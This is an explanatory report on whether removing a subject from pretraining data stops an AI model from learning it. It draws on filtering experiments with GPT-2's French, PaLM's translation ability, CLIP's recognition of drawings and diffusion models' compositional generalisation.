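# Does removing a subject from the training data stop a capable AI model from mastering it?

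## The case for removing data, and the case against it

Data filtering, which some researchers call dataset censorship, means removing chosen material from a training set before training an AI model on it. Developers routinely use it to discard duplicates, junk and pornography. AI safety researchers have also proposed using it to keep a model from ever acquiring a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They disagree about how well this can work, because large generative models (which write text or draw pictures on request) regularly do things that no single training example demonstrates.

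### How data becomes capability

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, the developer runs up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it and has it predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The model acquires knowledge through these adjustments, without anyone writing in facts or rules. A model that reliably continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" has stored that fact somewhere in its parameters, and one that predicts the next line of a worked proof has learned something about proofs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most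 of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers then find it hard to remove.

A filter removes documents before the model trains on them. Typically, a program searches each document for telltale terms or scores it with a classifier (a small model that sorts texts into kinds), then drops whatever exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. In this report, a domain is a subject, a style or a kind of data, such as virology, French or drawings. The forget domain is the one whose capability the developer wants to remove, and the retain domain is everything the model should keep.

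### Why removal appeals

A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes a proper effort to elicit it, which is separate from its willingness. Most developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it less willing but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. Users then find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusals. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this kind of safeguard suppression and contrast it with removal, which should leave no knowledge to elicit. The intuition in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group EleutherAI of its experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, is that someone who wants a bomb gets little from a model with no knowledge of bombs, however readily it complies.

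The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers can also try to erase knowledge after pretraining, which is called machine unlearning, but Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have undone even the most robust methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Researchers judge unlearning against training a new model without the offending data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that the literature calls this the "gold standard", a term they deliberately keep in quotation marks. Filtering is therefore the most favourable case for removal. If a capability survives in a model that never saw the data, we should not expect any method of erasing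 it afterwards to do better.

Advocates also think that removing data would leave a model nearly as useful. *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that an AI that knows nothing is safe and useless, but suggests that developers could give up a little knowledge and gain a lot of safety. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dangerous information is "fairly narrow and self-contained", so a model without it should be about as good at everything else.

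Developers have partly adopted the idea. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in the full paper on the EleutherAI experiment, list several leading companies that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a trial at Anthropic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more limited filtering, which removes sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no company reporting safety filtering had published how much data it removed or how this affected the model's capabilities.

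### The argument that capability survives

The opposing argument comes in several versions. Written out in full, it needs four steps:

1. Capable generative models generalise: they produce correct outputs of kinds that their training examples did not contain. (Empirical.)
2. The material that a filter removes is related to the material that it leaves. The two share components, or the first follows from the second. (Empirical, with a different answer for each domain.)
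3. A model can exploit that relation, and get from what remains to what is missing. (Empirical, with a different answer for each domain and each model.)
4. So the capability can survive the removal. (This follows from the first three.)

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Generalisation is much of what makes these models useful. But it comes in degrees, and step 1 doesn't specify how far models generalise.

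Step 2 is where the forum post quoted above parts company with the critics. If dangerous information really is self-contained, the argument stops there. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give a toy example of why it might not be. Take a model with six elementary notions: ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops. A cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a cat that is big and striped; a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Now delete the tiger. All six notions stay, because cats and zebras need them, and a user who describes a big striped cat has brought the tiger back. Deleting "striped" as well would spoil the zebra. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with real subject matter: high-school chemistry contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent that would be absurdly broad. (They add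 that a formula is a long way from a finished substance.)

The argument depends most on step 3, which gets the least attention. Two bodies of knowledge can be closely related even when there is no practical way to derive one from the other. A student who knows Euclid's axioms has, in a sense, everything needed to prove his theorems, but most students could not prove many of them unaided. Siddiqui and colleagues write that large models "may be able to" rebuild removed knowledge from the concepts that remain, and that caution is appropriate. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

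Some evidence also counts against the simplest form of the argument, that removing data works less well as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models of many sizes and found that filtering became more effective with scale. Their measure compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, so a large filtered model could still perform better on medicine than a small filtered one while trailing further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Even so, critics who expect size alone to make up for the missing data have to explain this result.

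Step 4 is weaker than it seems. If a capability can survive removal, a developer cannot promise its absence, but that doesn't settle how much survives or how hard it is to restore the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept the argument as a reason against absolute guarantees. They still favour removal because most people who would misuse a model have limited money, data and skill, and making misuse harder stops many of them. The useful measure is therefore how much data, computation or money it takes to make a filtered model perform as well on the removed subject as an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

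A separate objection, which holds even if removal works perfectly, is that it deprives legitimate users of knowledge they need. Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Vaccine developers, for example, need virology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them in its own work.

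### Three routes, with chess as the example

Suppose a developer filters everything about chess out of a large collection of web text and trains a language model on the rest, yet the model can play chess. This could have happened in three ways.

The first possibility is leftover data, material from the forget domain that the filter missed. The filter may have searched for the English word "chess" and missed German pages about *Schach*, a novel that includes a tournament, or a bare list of moves. Knowledge from such data would probably be patchy. The model might recite the opening moves of the Sicilian Defence but get the rules for pawns wrong. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case from image generation. CommonCanvas was trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, and its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw him,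 because people had shared holiday photographs from places like Disney World.

Researchers disagree about how clean the data must be. Siddiqui and colleagues hold that a filter has to find nearly all the relevant material, whereas *On excluding dangerous information from training* expects a moderately low miss rate to be enough, because models learn so little from any one document. The second position becomes harder to defend if later models learn more from fewer examples.

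The chess ability could also come from generalisation, even if the filter missed nothing. In compositional generalisation, the model combines parts it has seen into something it has not. Web text includes plenty about shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in which the bishop and rook move as they do in chess and the aim is also to trap the king. Draughts is played on an eight-by-eight board. A model could put together something close to chess from these. Another form is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts spread over its training data, with none of them in the prompt. Newspapers describe stalemates in negotiations, ministers who are mere pawns, and opening gambits. None of those articles belongs to the forget domain, but together they point to a game that has expendable pieces and can end without a winner. A better chess filter would not prevent such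 generalisation, because the developer would have to remove text about shogi and a fair amount of political journalism.

In the last case, resupply, the trained model cannot play at all until a user pastes the rules into the prompt, connects the model to a search engine, or fine-tunes it on a database of games. Shumailov and colleagues named the prompt version "ununlearning" and wrote it as a rough equation, M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X), where M is the original model, M′ is the model without the knowledge, and X is the questions about the forbidden subject. With the right text in its prompt, the second model answers about as well as the first. They support this with worked examples but no measurements, and the equation surely fails for some tasks. A page of rules would let a model make legal moves, but it would not supply the experience of a million games. No filter on pretraining data can block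 resupply. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen prompts and search results, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer.

### Facts, skills and combinations

"Chess" in this example covers several things, and removing data may not affect them all equally. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically localised, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A finer division is more useful for comparing experiments.

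Some facts cannot be worked out from related material. Reasoning about board games would not reveal that Bobby Fischer won the world chess title in 1972, or what the rule for castling is, since that rule is a convention that could easily have been different. If a filter catches every mention of such a fact, and nothing left in the data implies it, the model will not know it until someone supplies it again. Other facts follow from what remains. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out that a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may even output a particular telephone number when no document containing it remains in the data, because the model has learned what telephone numbers look like. But it would have no way of knowing whose number it was, so this is a poor example of a fact surviving removal.

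A model can learn some chess skills, such as looking several moves ahead, partly from other games, programming and puzzles, so removing chess texts takes away only some of the practice. Recognizing particular positions probably does depend on seeing many of them.

Removal looks weakest when the removed subject combines others that remain in the data. If a developer removed only the texts about chess programs and kept those on chess and on programming, the model would probably still write a passable chess program. The worry about high-school chemistry is of the same type.

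Casper and colleagues find a pattern in the experiments so far that fits this division fairly well. Filtering seems to build lasting safeguards when it covers whole fields of science or engineering, but to be less effective for niche scientific topics or simple propensities such as toxic language. One conjecture is that filtering a niche topic does less because it leaves all the neighbouring material in place. Casper and colleagues also warn that published reports often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes close comparison difficult.

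### How to test a filtered model

A low score in chess does not by itself show that a filter worked, because the model may be too small to play well on any data or may be refusing to play. A fair test compares two models of the same size, trained with the same settings on the same data, except that one model's data was filtered. EleutherAI built its experiment this way so it could attribute any difference in capability to the filtering.

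The experimenter first tests both twins on the forget domain and the retain domain, with no help in the prompt. A good filter produces a wide gap between the twins on the forget domain and almost none on the retain domain. The experimenter then repeats the tests with the relevant material in the prompt, which is the easiest way to resupply what was filtered out. Finally, the experimenter fine-tunes the filtered twin on material from the forget domain and records how much fine-tuning it needs to catch up. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a useful control, because if forget-domain scores jump after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the model already had the knowledge and something was suppressing it. Even a long recovery may be a weak barrier, since Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For many attackers, the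 data may be harder to get than the computing power. Small gaps between twins also mean little, because two training runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently.

Researchers usually test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning, still uses it. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. If an unfiltered model scored 55% and an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data scored 30%, the filter would have removed 25 of the 30 percentage points that reflect knowledge rather than guessing. For the retain domain, the knowledge a model is meant to keep, researchers often use MMLU, a similar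 test covering many academic subjects.

WMDP is a proxy because a public list of real weapons questions would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and screened out sensitive details. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. Bogen and colleagues object that the format does not test open-ended reasoning, including reasoning about material a user supplies in the prompt. WMDP therefore tests knowledge of facts better than the ability to combine them, and the argument that a capability survives data removal is strongest for that ability.

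The paired test also cannot show why a filtered model scores well above chance with no material on the subject in its prompt. The filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have generalised from the rest of its training data. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary the number of forget-domain documents left in the training data, by tightening the filter or adding back a known number, then retrain the model and check whether the score changes.

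## French text and drawings: when leftover data looks like generalisation

Searches of the training data for two well-known models found subjects that the models had seemed to master without being trained on them. One was a language model that could translate some French even though its developers had removed foreign-language pages from the data. The other was an image-recognition model that handled drawings well, supposedly because it had learned so much from photographs.

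### GPT-2's French

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on WebText, a 40-gigabyte collection of text from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) say in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed non-English pages from it. They still tested the model on translating English into French. Their prompt gave several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign for the model to continue.

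Radford and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several early systems that had learned to translate without example translations, though the best such system scored 33.5. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-2's very strong English. A model that recognises a few French words can guess the rest of a plausible English sentence, but it can't write French that way.

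The result surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over the training data. It found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. Developers of systems that learn translation without example translations typically used about 500 times as much French. Some of the remaining French was especially useful for learning translation, because it appeared on English pages next to its meaning in English. One news story quoted a Canadian politician's French post about lying, followed by "which translates as" and the English version. A filter that classifies whole pages by language would probably keep such a page, because most of it is in English.

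So GPT-2 did not learn its French from English alone. The 10 megabytes of French in its training data were enough for it to get the gist of the language, but it could hardly write it, and 5 BLEU is a very poor translation score. The result gives some support to the claim, sometimes made about it, that a model needs little data.

### What a 99% filter leaves behind

The same calculation applies to any filter. If a domain contains D tokens and the filter catches a fraction r of them (its recall), D × (1 − r) tokens stay in the training data. A filter that catches 99% of a domain of one billion tokens leaves ten million.

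Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, counted about 2.5 million French tokens in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. A filter that removes 99% of a billion tokens would leave ten million, four times as many. It would have to remove 99.75% to match the amount of French in OpenWebText, and 99.99% to leave only 100,000 tokens. A narrower domain is easier to filter, since removing 99% of ten million tokens also leaves 100,000.

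The same filter looks better when the leftover text is measured as a share of the training data. Ten million tokens in a training set of one trillion is 0.001%, about a fortieth of the share of French in OpenWebText. It isn't clear whether the amount or the share matters more. Blevins and Zettlemoyer offer one relevant comparison. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on an estimated 222 million foreign tokens, or 0.78% of its data. The corpus behind another model, T5, had more foreign text, about 406 million tokens, but a smaller share, 0.22%. RoBERTa did better on foreign grammar. This suggests that the share matters more, but T5 also had no symbols for many non-Latin scripts and replaced them with a placeholder, which would have held it back in any case.

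T5's corpus still contained hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens after a classifier had been run to exclude non-English text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer used a language detector to label six supposedly English corpora line by line and found foreign text in all of them. Because the detector makes mistakes, they also checked 200 of the flagged lines in each corpus by hand. In OpenWebText, 175 of the 200 were entirely in another language, 4 mixed languages, 2 were translations, and most of the others were false alarms.

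Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested how well English models could label foreign words as nouns, verbs and so on. T5 beat a deliberately multilingual model on German and Portuguese. For RoBERTa, the amount of text in a language predicted performance better than the language's similarity to English did, as one would expect if the ability came from leftover data. But this is a correlation, and they did not take the obvious next step of retraining the models on text verified as English. They thought this was close to impossible, because classifiers make errors and nobody can read that much text.

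### Removing the translations

Google researchers came closer to the missing experiment in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023). They studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that could translate between many languages although nobody had deliberately given it translations. They searched its training data for passages that mix English with another language, then searched those passages for sentences that translate each other. Only 0.34% of all passages in the training data contained such a pair, but these held more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. The French pairs alone were enough to train a dedicated translation system that scored within about a point of one trained on the same number of professionally collected pairs.

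They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and removed material in stages. First they took out passages containing translations, then everything else that mixed languages, and finally all remaining non-English text. Each time they added other data to keep the total the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

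| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Other mixed-language text removed too | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All other non-English text removed too | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations cut the smaller model's score by more than half, although they made up only 0.5% of its training data. The larger model's score fell by less than a tenth. Translation draws on knowledge of each language, and a great deal of separate French and English text remained in the larger model's training data. This seems to have been enough for it to connect the two languages.

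The last row is harder to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 72% of its score with supposedly no foreign text. It could have generalised from English, which shares an alphabet and thousands of words with French, or it could have learned from leftover French text. If the language detector missed foreign text at the rate Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated for T5's corpus, about 230 million foreign tokens remained in the last training set of about 105 billion. Briakou and colleagues mention both explanations. They add that the surviving ability was confined to languages in the Latin script, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a shared script would also help a model learn from leftover text. They say they measured the effect of removing most of a type of content, not all of it.

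The table is only partly comparable with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text became more effective as models grew, which it also appears to contradict. Briakou and colleagues tested only two sizes and gave both the same amount of data, so the larger model was probably undertrained. They also compared translation scores, while Rathi and Radford measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. Still, someone who removed only the translations and looked only at the 1-billion-parameter model would have badly overestimated the same filter's effect on a model eight times larger.

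Later experiments also support the importance of translations, but they found a larger loss. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual data cut the average score over six translation directions from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, at most 17% of the bilingual data, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the text in which writers switch between languages, 72% of the bilingual data, raised it to 12.4. The number of tokens a filter misses can therefore be a poor guide to how much ability the missed text preserves.

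Part of that loss was a failure to answer in the right language. When asked for German, the model trained without bilingual data wrote German only 44% of the time, against 87% for the unfiltered model. The German it did write was also worse, so the loss was real, but smaller than the headline score suggests. Briakou and colleagues saw something similar in the full, unfiltered PaLM model. Writing "Français:" in the prompt instead of "French:", and likewise for the other languages, raised the share of answers in the right language from 69% to 97%. With five example translations in the prompt, the wording stopped mattering. Anyone testing a filtered model therefore has to try several prompts before concluding that it can't do something.

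*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model trained without any deliberately added translations was right more often about individual words that happened to appear alongside their translations in its data than about other words. The paper also reports that when all the translations came at the start of training, the resulting ability had disappeared by the later checkpoints. Leftover documents may therefore matter less if they appear only early in training. But the documents that a filter misses will usually be scattered throughout training, so a developer can't count on this.

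### CLIP and the missing drawings

The second case concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that recognises images but does not generate them. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. One part turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training moves the lists closer together for matching pairs and further apart for mismatched ones. To identify an animal, a user compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest caption.

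Earlier recognition systems mostly trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection made up almost entirely of photographs, and they did badly on sketches and paintings. CLIP did much better, but it had trained on pictures from all over the web, which is full of drawings. Many researchers nevertheless took its results as evidence that a model with enough varied data can generalise to a kind of image it has not seen.

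In 2023, one group of researchers tried to rule this out by deleting the training images that most resembled the test images. CLIP still did well, which seemed to support generalisation. But they had deleted only near-copies of particular drawings and left the others. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, around 11 million images, still consisted of "renditions", the paper's term for drawings, paintings and the like. An experimenter who trusted the earlier filter would have credited the model with generalising from photographs to drawings, which it never had to do.

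For their own experiment, they started from about 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, because photographs keep fine detail on surfaces such as fur and bark, whereas sketches, clip art and most paintings simplify or flatten it. They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers, then ran the classifiers over the whole collection.

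Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept an image only if the classifier labelled it a photograph with high confidence, whereas an ordinary filter discards whatever looks like a drawing and keeps the rest, including ambiguous images. They set the threshold so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation sample were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs. They also built a set of 16 million renditions in the same way and cleaned the standard test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions.

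Then they trained new CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. Accuracy on the cleaned tests came out as follows.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when trained without them, but none on photographs. Renditions made up only about 8 to 14% of the random sample used for comparison. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and the proportion of accuracy lost hardly changed. They expect the same at larger sizes but couldn't test this because they had run out of clean images.

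This takes away one of the better-known examples of a large model generalising across domains. It does not show that nothing carries over between domains, because 17.8% is far above the less than 1% that guessing would score on tests with hundreds of categories. Some of the remaining accuracy may still come from leftover data. On a separate test sample, 5% of the images that the classifier accepted were not photographs. At that rate, the 57 million images would include close to three million that are not photographs. Many of those would be collages and other borderline cases rather than drawings, but 17.8% is still best read as an upper limit on what CLIP got from photographs alone.

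The experiment also bears on how durable a filter is. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed from photographs, such as what shape a dog is, even though they could not yet apply it to a sketch. A model can therefore score low on a removed domain and still need few examples to learn it. These models were trained from scratch on mixtures, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning a finished model would need, but they are not encouraging for anyone who hopes to make recovery difficult.

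This evidence doesn't settle whether an image generator could draw in a style it had never seen. A model can recognise a sketched dog if the sketch is merely closer to "dog" than to the other captions, but to draw one it must get every line roughly right. GPT-2's French suggests that missing data hurts a model more when it has to produce something than when it has to recognise it. Briakou and colleagues' results suggest the same, since they found non-English text critical for translation out of English.

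### When a missing domain matters less

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every kind of rendition at once. A developer might instead remove only one style, such as pencil sketches, and keep similar ones, such as cartoons and oil paintings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines this difference using purpose-built training sets. Its main finding is that CLIP needs a variety of domains in training before it can generalise to a new one. A model trained only on photographs has little reason to learn that a dog drawn without fur is still a dog, but adding cartoons and paintings makes this hard to avoid learning.

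This would explain why advocates and critics of filtering can each cite experiments that support them. Removing a whole family of styles does serious damage, while removing one style from it does less. Casper and colleagues reported a similar pattern for text, where filters worked better on entire fields of science than on niche topics.

The same paper also reports that, counterintuitively, adding sketches of some subjects to the training data can make CLIP worse at recognising sketches of others. Suppose the data includes plenty of photographs of dogs, along with sketches of cars and houses but none of dogs. In some setups, CLIP was worse at recognising a sketched dog after this kind of training than after training with no sketches at all. One possible reason is that the model learns to associate the sketch style with the few things it has seen sketched. Having all the parts in the data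 therefore does not guarantee that a model will combine them, which is a problem for the argument that a capability must survive because its components did.

### How much each leftover is worth

The French and CLIP experiments mostly compare a lot of data with almost none. Filters in practice land somewhere between, and *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) gives an idea of what happens there. The paper estimates how often individual concepts, such as a species of bird or a model of car, appear in both image and caption in four training sets ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs. It compares these counts with CLIP models' performance on 17 classification tests and two retrieval tests, and does a similar comparison for image generators. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the count:

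accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of examples of the concept, and b is the accuracy gained by multiplying that number by ten. Each further gain of b takes ten times as much data, which makes it hard to teach a model a concept and also hard to prevent it from learning one. Suppose b is 10 percentage points and a model reaches 70% on a concept with a million examples. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 10,000, and the formula predicts that the retrained model will still reach 50%. Catching 99.9% brings it to 40%. Each additional nine in the filter's recall lowers the predicted accuracy by another 10 points and is generally harder to achieve than the last.

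These numbers are invented, and the formula comes from comparing common concepts with rare ones, not from deleting examples of a single concept and retraining. Common concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons. The formula can't apply at zero examples, where the logarithm is undefined. The CLIP model trained only on photographs is a better guide there, and its results suggest that accuracy stays well above chance when related material remains in the training data.

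If the logarithmic pattern does hold for filtered domains, the first few leftovers are worth the most. Rathi and Radford found something like this in their medical experiment when they deliberately corrupted the filter's labels. Starting from a fairly accurate filter, a small increase in errors made it much less effective, while further errors added to an already bad filter made less difference. (Radford was also the first author of the GPT-2 paper, and the newer one cites GPT-2's French as a case of a model learning from short foreign passages in English documents.)

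That goes against the hope, in the forum post on excluding dangerous information, that a moderately low miss rate would be enough. The post was right that scattered fragments may teach a model very little, as GPT-2's attempts at French show. But GPT-2 was small by later standards, and Rathi and Radford suggest that large enough models might learn dangerous capabilities from the few samples a filter misses.

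A developer can respond as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, by keeping only what is clearly safe. Their strict threshold accepted only about 40% of the real photographs, and they kept 57 million of 200 million images. This loss was acceptable because they wanted a clean experiment, not the best possible model. Rathi and Radford tried a milder version, lowering the threshold so that their filter caught more medical text along with more harmless text. Losing harmless text affected larger models less than small ones, but performance on everything else still fell as the filter became more aggressive.

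## Image generators that combine concepts seen only apart

The CLIP experiments tested recognition, so they don't show what an image generator can draw when its training data lacks the requested picture. Generators do seem able to combine some concepts. Early ones drew avocado-shaped chairs, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight generator, draws lizards and goldfish in colours that no lizard or goldfish has. But when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, the same model tends to keep the panda's usual colours and tint the background or the lighting instead.

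Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) give these examples in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* and ask why some combinations work and others fail. Web data is poorly suited to answering this question, because nobody can be sure that several hundred million pictures include no blue panda. They and later researchers therefore built small artificial datasets in which they chose every picture.

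### How a diffusion model draws something it has not seen

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training covers every level of noise, from a slight grain to pure static. To generate a picture, the model starts with static and a prompt and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts, until a clean picture remains.

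This training procedure doesn't specify what the network should do with a prompt it has never seen. Suppose the data includes red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but no blue triangles. A network that had only memorised what goes with each caption could respond to "blue triangle" with a blue circle or a smudge, and still have performed perfectly in training. A network could instead learn one adjustment for "triangle", which straightens the edges of a shape of any colour, and another for "blue", which turns any shape blue. The prompt "blue triangle" would then trigger both adjustments and produce a blue triangle.

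This can be written as an equation. At each step the network in effect estimates a score, s, which is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the noisy picture x more probable. If the two words act separately, then

s(x | triangle, blue) = s(x) + [s(x | triangle) − s(x)] + [s(x | blue) − s(x)]

The first term moves the pixels towards any plausible picture, and each bracket adds the push from one word. Scores are slopes of log-probabilities, so adding them is the same as multiplying probabilities. The finished picture therefore has to be probable both as a triangle and as something blue. The equation is exact only if the two labels are independent given the noisy picture.

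Some systems do this addition explicitly. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that add the scores of concepts chosen in advance, and introduces one that finds the concepts inside a trained model. The new method starts from one picture of a combination missing from the training data, such as a handwritten digit in a new colour, uses it to locate patterns the model has already learned, and combines them. The results were better than what the model drew when given the nearest combination it had trained on. This is partly resupply, though, because someone has to provide a picture of the target.

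An ordinary generator takes in the whole prompt at once, and it is less clear that it does anything like this addition internally. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025). One model had failed to draw scenes with more objects than it saw in training. Rebuilding the network so that each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the instructions enabled it to draw them. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the same structure in SDXL, a widely used open-weight generator.

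### The grid of shapes

The possible images can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each shape and a column for each colour, so that each cell is one combination. The experimenter trains a model on some cells and holds out the rest, keeping at least one trained cell in every row and column. The model has then been trained on every shape and every colour, and the experimenter tests whether it can generate the held-out combinations.

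Okawa and colleagues used three features with two values each (circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small), which gave eight combinations. They trained the model on 5,000 images of only four combinations, the large red circle and the three that differed from it in a single feature. The model received three digits, one per feature, instead of a written prompt, so that it could not fail by misunderstanding a sentence. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they had the model draw all eight combinations and used simple classifiers to identify the shape, colour and size of each drawing.

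| Combination | In the training data? | Features that differ from the nearest trained combination | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle | Yes | 0 | First |
| Small red triangle, small blue circle, large blue triangle | No | 1 | Next; the blue ones at around epoch 20 |
| Small blue triangle | No | 2 | Around epoch 40 |

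The model eventually drew all of them. It learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but until the tenth it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour in its data. It took longest to learn the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two features from everything it had seen. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth feature, the model again learned the combinations closest to its training data first.

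They also tried photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the features. The pattern held only in part. The model didn't master every combination in the time they gave it, and it mastered one held-out combination before some of the trained ones, which they attributed to the larger number of women in the data. They warn against applying the results directly to large generators. Even so, the cube experiment shows that a diffusion model can draw a combination that its data certainly didn't include, so leftover data can't explain the result.

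### Multiplying the parts

To draw a small blue triangle, the model has to get the size, the colour and the shape right in the same picture. If its chances of doing so are independent, they multiply:

P(combination) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table works this out for combinations of two, four and eight parts.

| Success on each part | Two parts | Four parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
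| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

When a combination has four parts, going from 50% to 90% success on each makes success on the combination about ten times as likely. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly while the model improves steadily at each part. In the cube experiment, the model could already control shape and size while it still could not make a distant combination blue. If shape and size are always right and the colour is always wrong, the average across the three is 67%, even though the model has never drawn what the prompt specified.

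Okawa and colleagues also model how long this takes. Suppose the model has a fixed chance p of learning each of n parts at every training step, and never forgets one. The chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1%, a single part has an even chance of being in place after 69 steps. For all the parts to have an even chance of being in place together, four parts take 183 steps, eight take 248 and sixteen take 315. Each doubling adds fewer than 70 steps, so elaborate combinations appear fairly soon after simple ones.

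Okawa and colleagues defined the accuracy on a combination as the product of the three classifiers' outputs, so their result was bound to be a product. They did find that the model learned the parts of an unseen combination at different times, and that the slowest part held back the whole. The chances of getting each part right may not be independent. If a model gets each of four parts right 90% of the time, its true success rate on the whole combination could be anything from 60%, if the errors never fall on the same picture, to 90%, if they always do.

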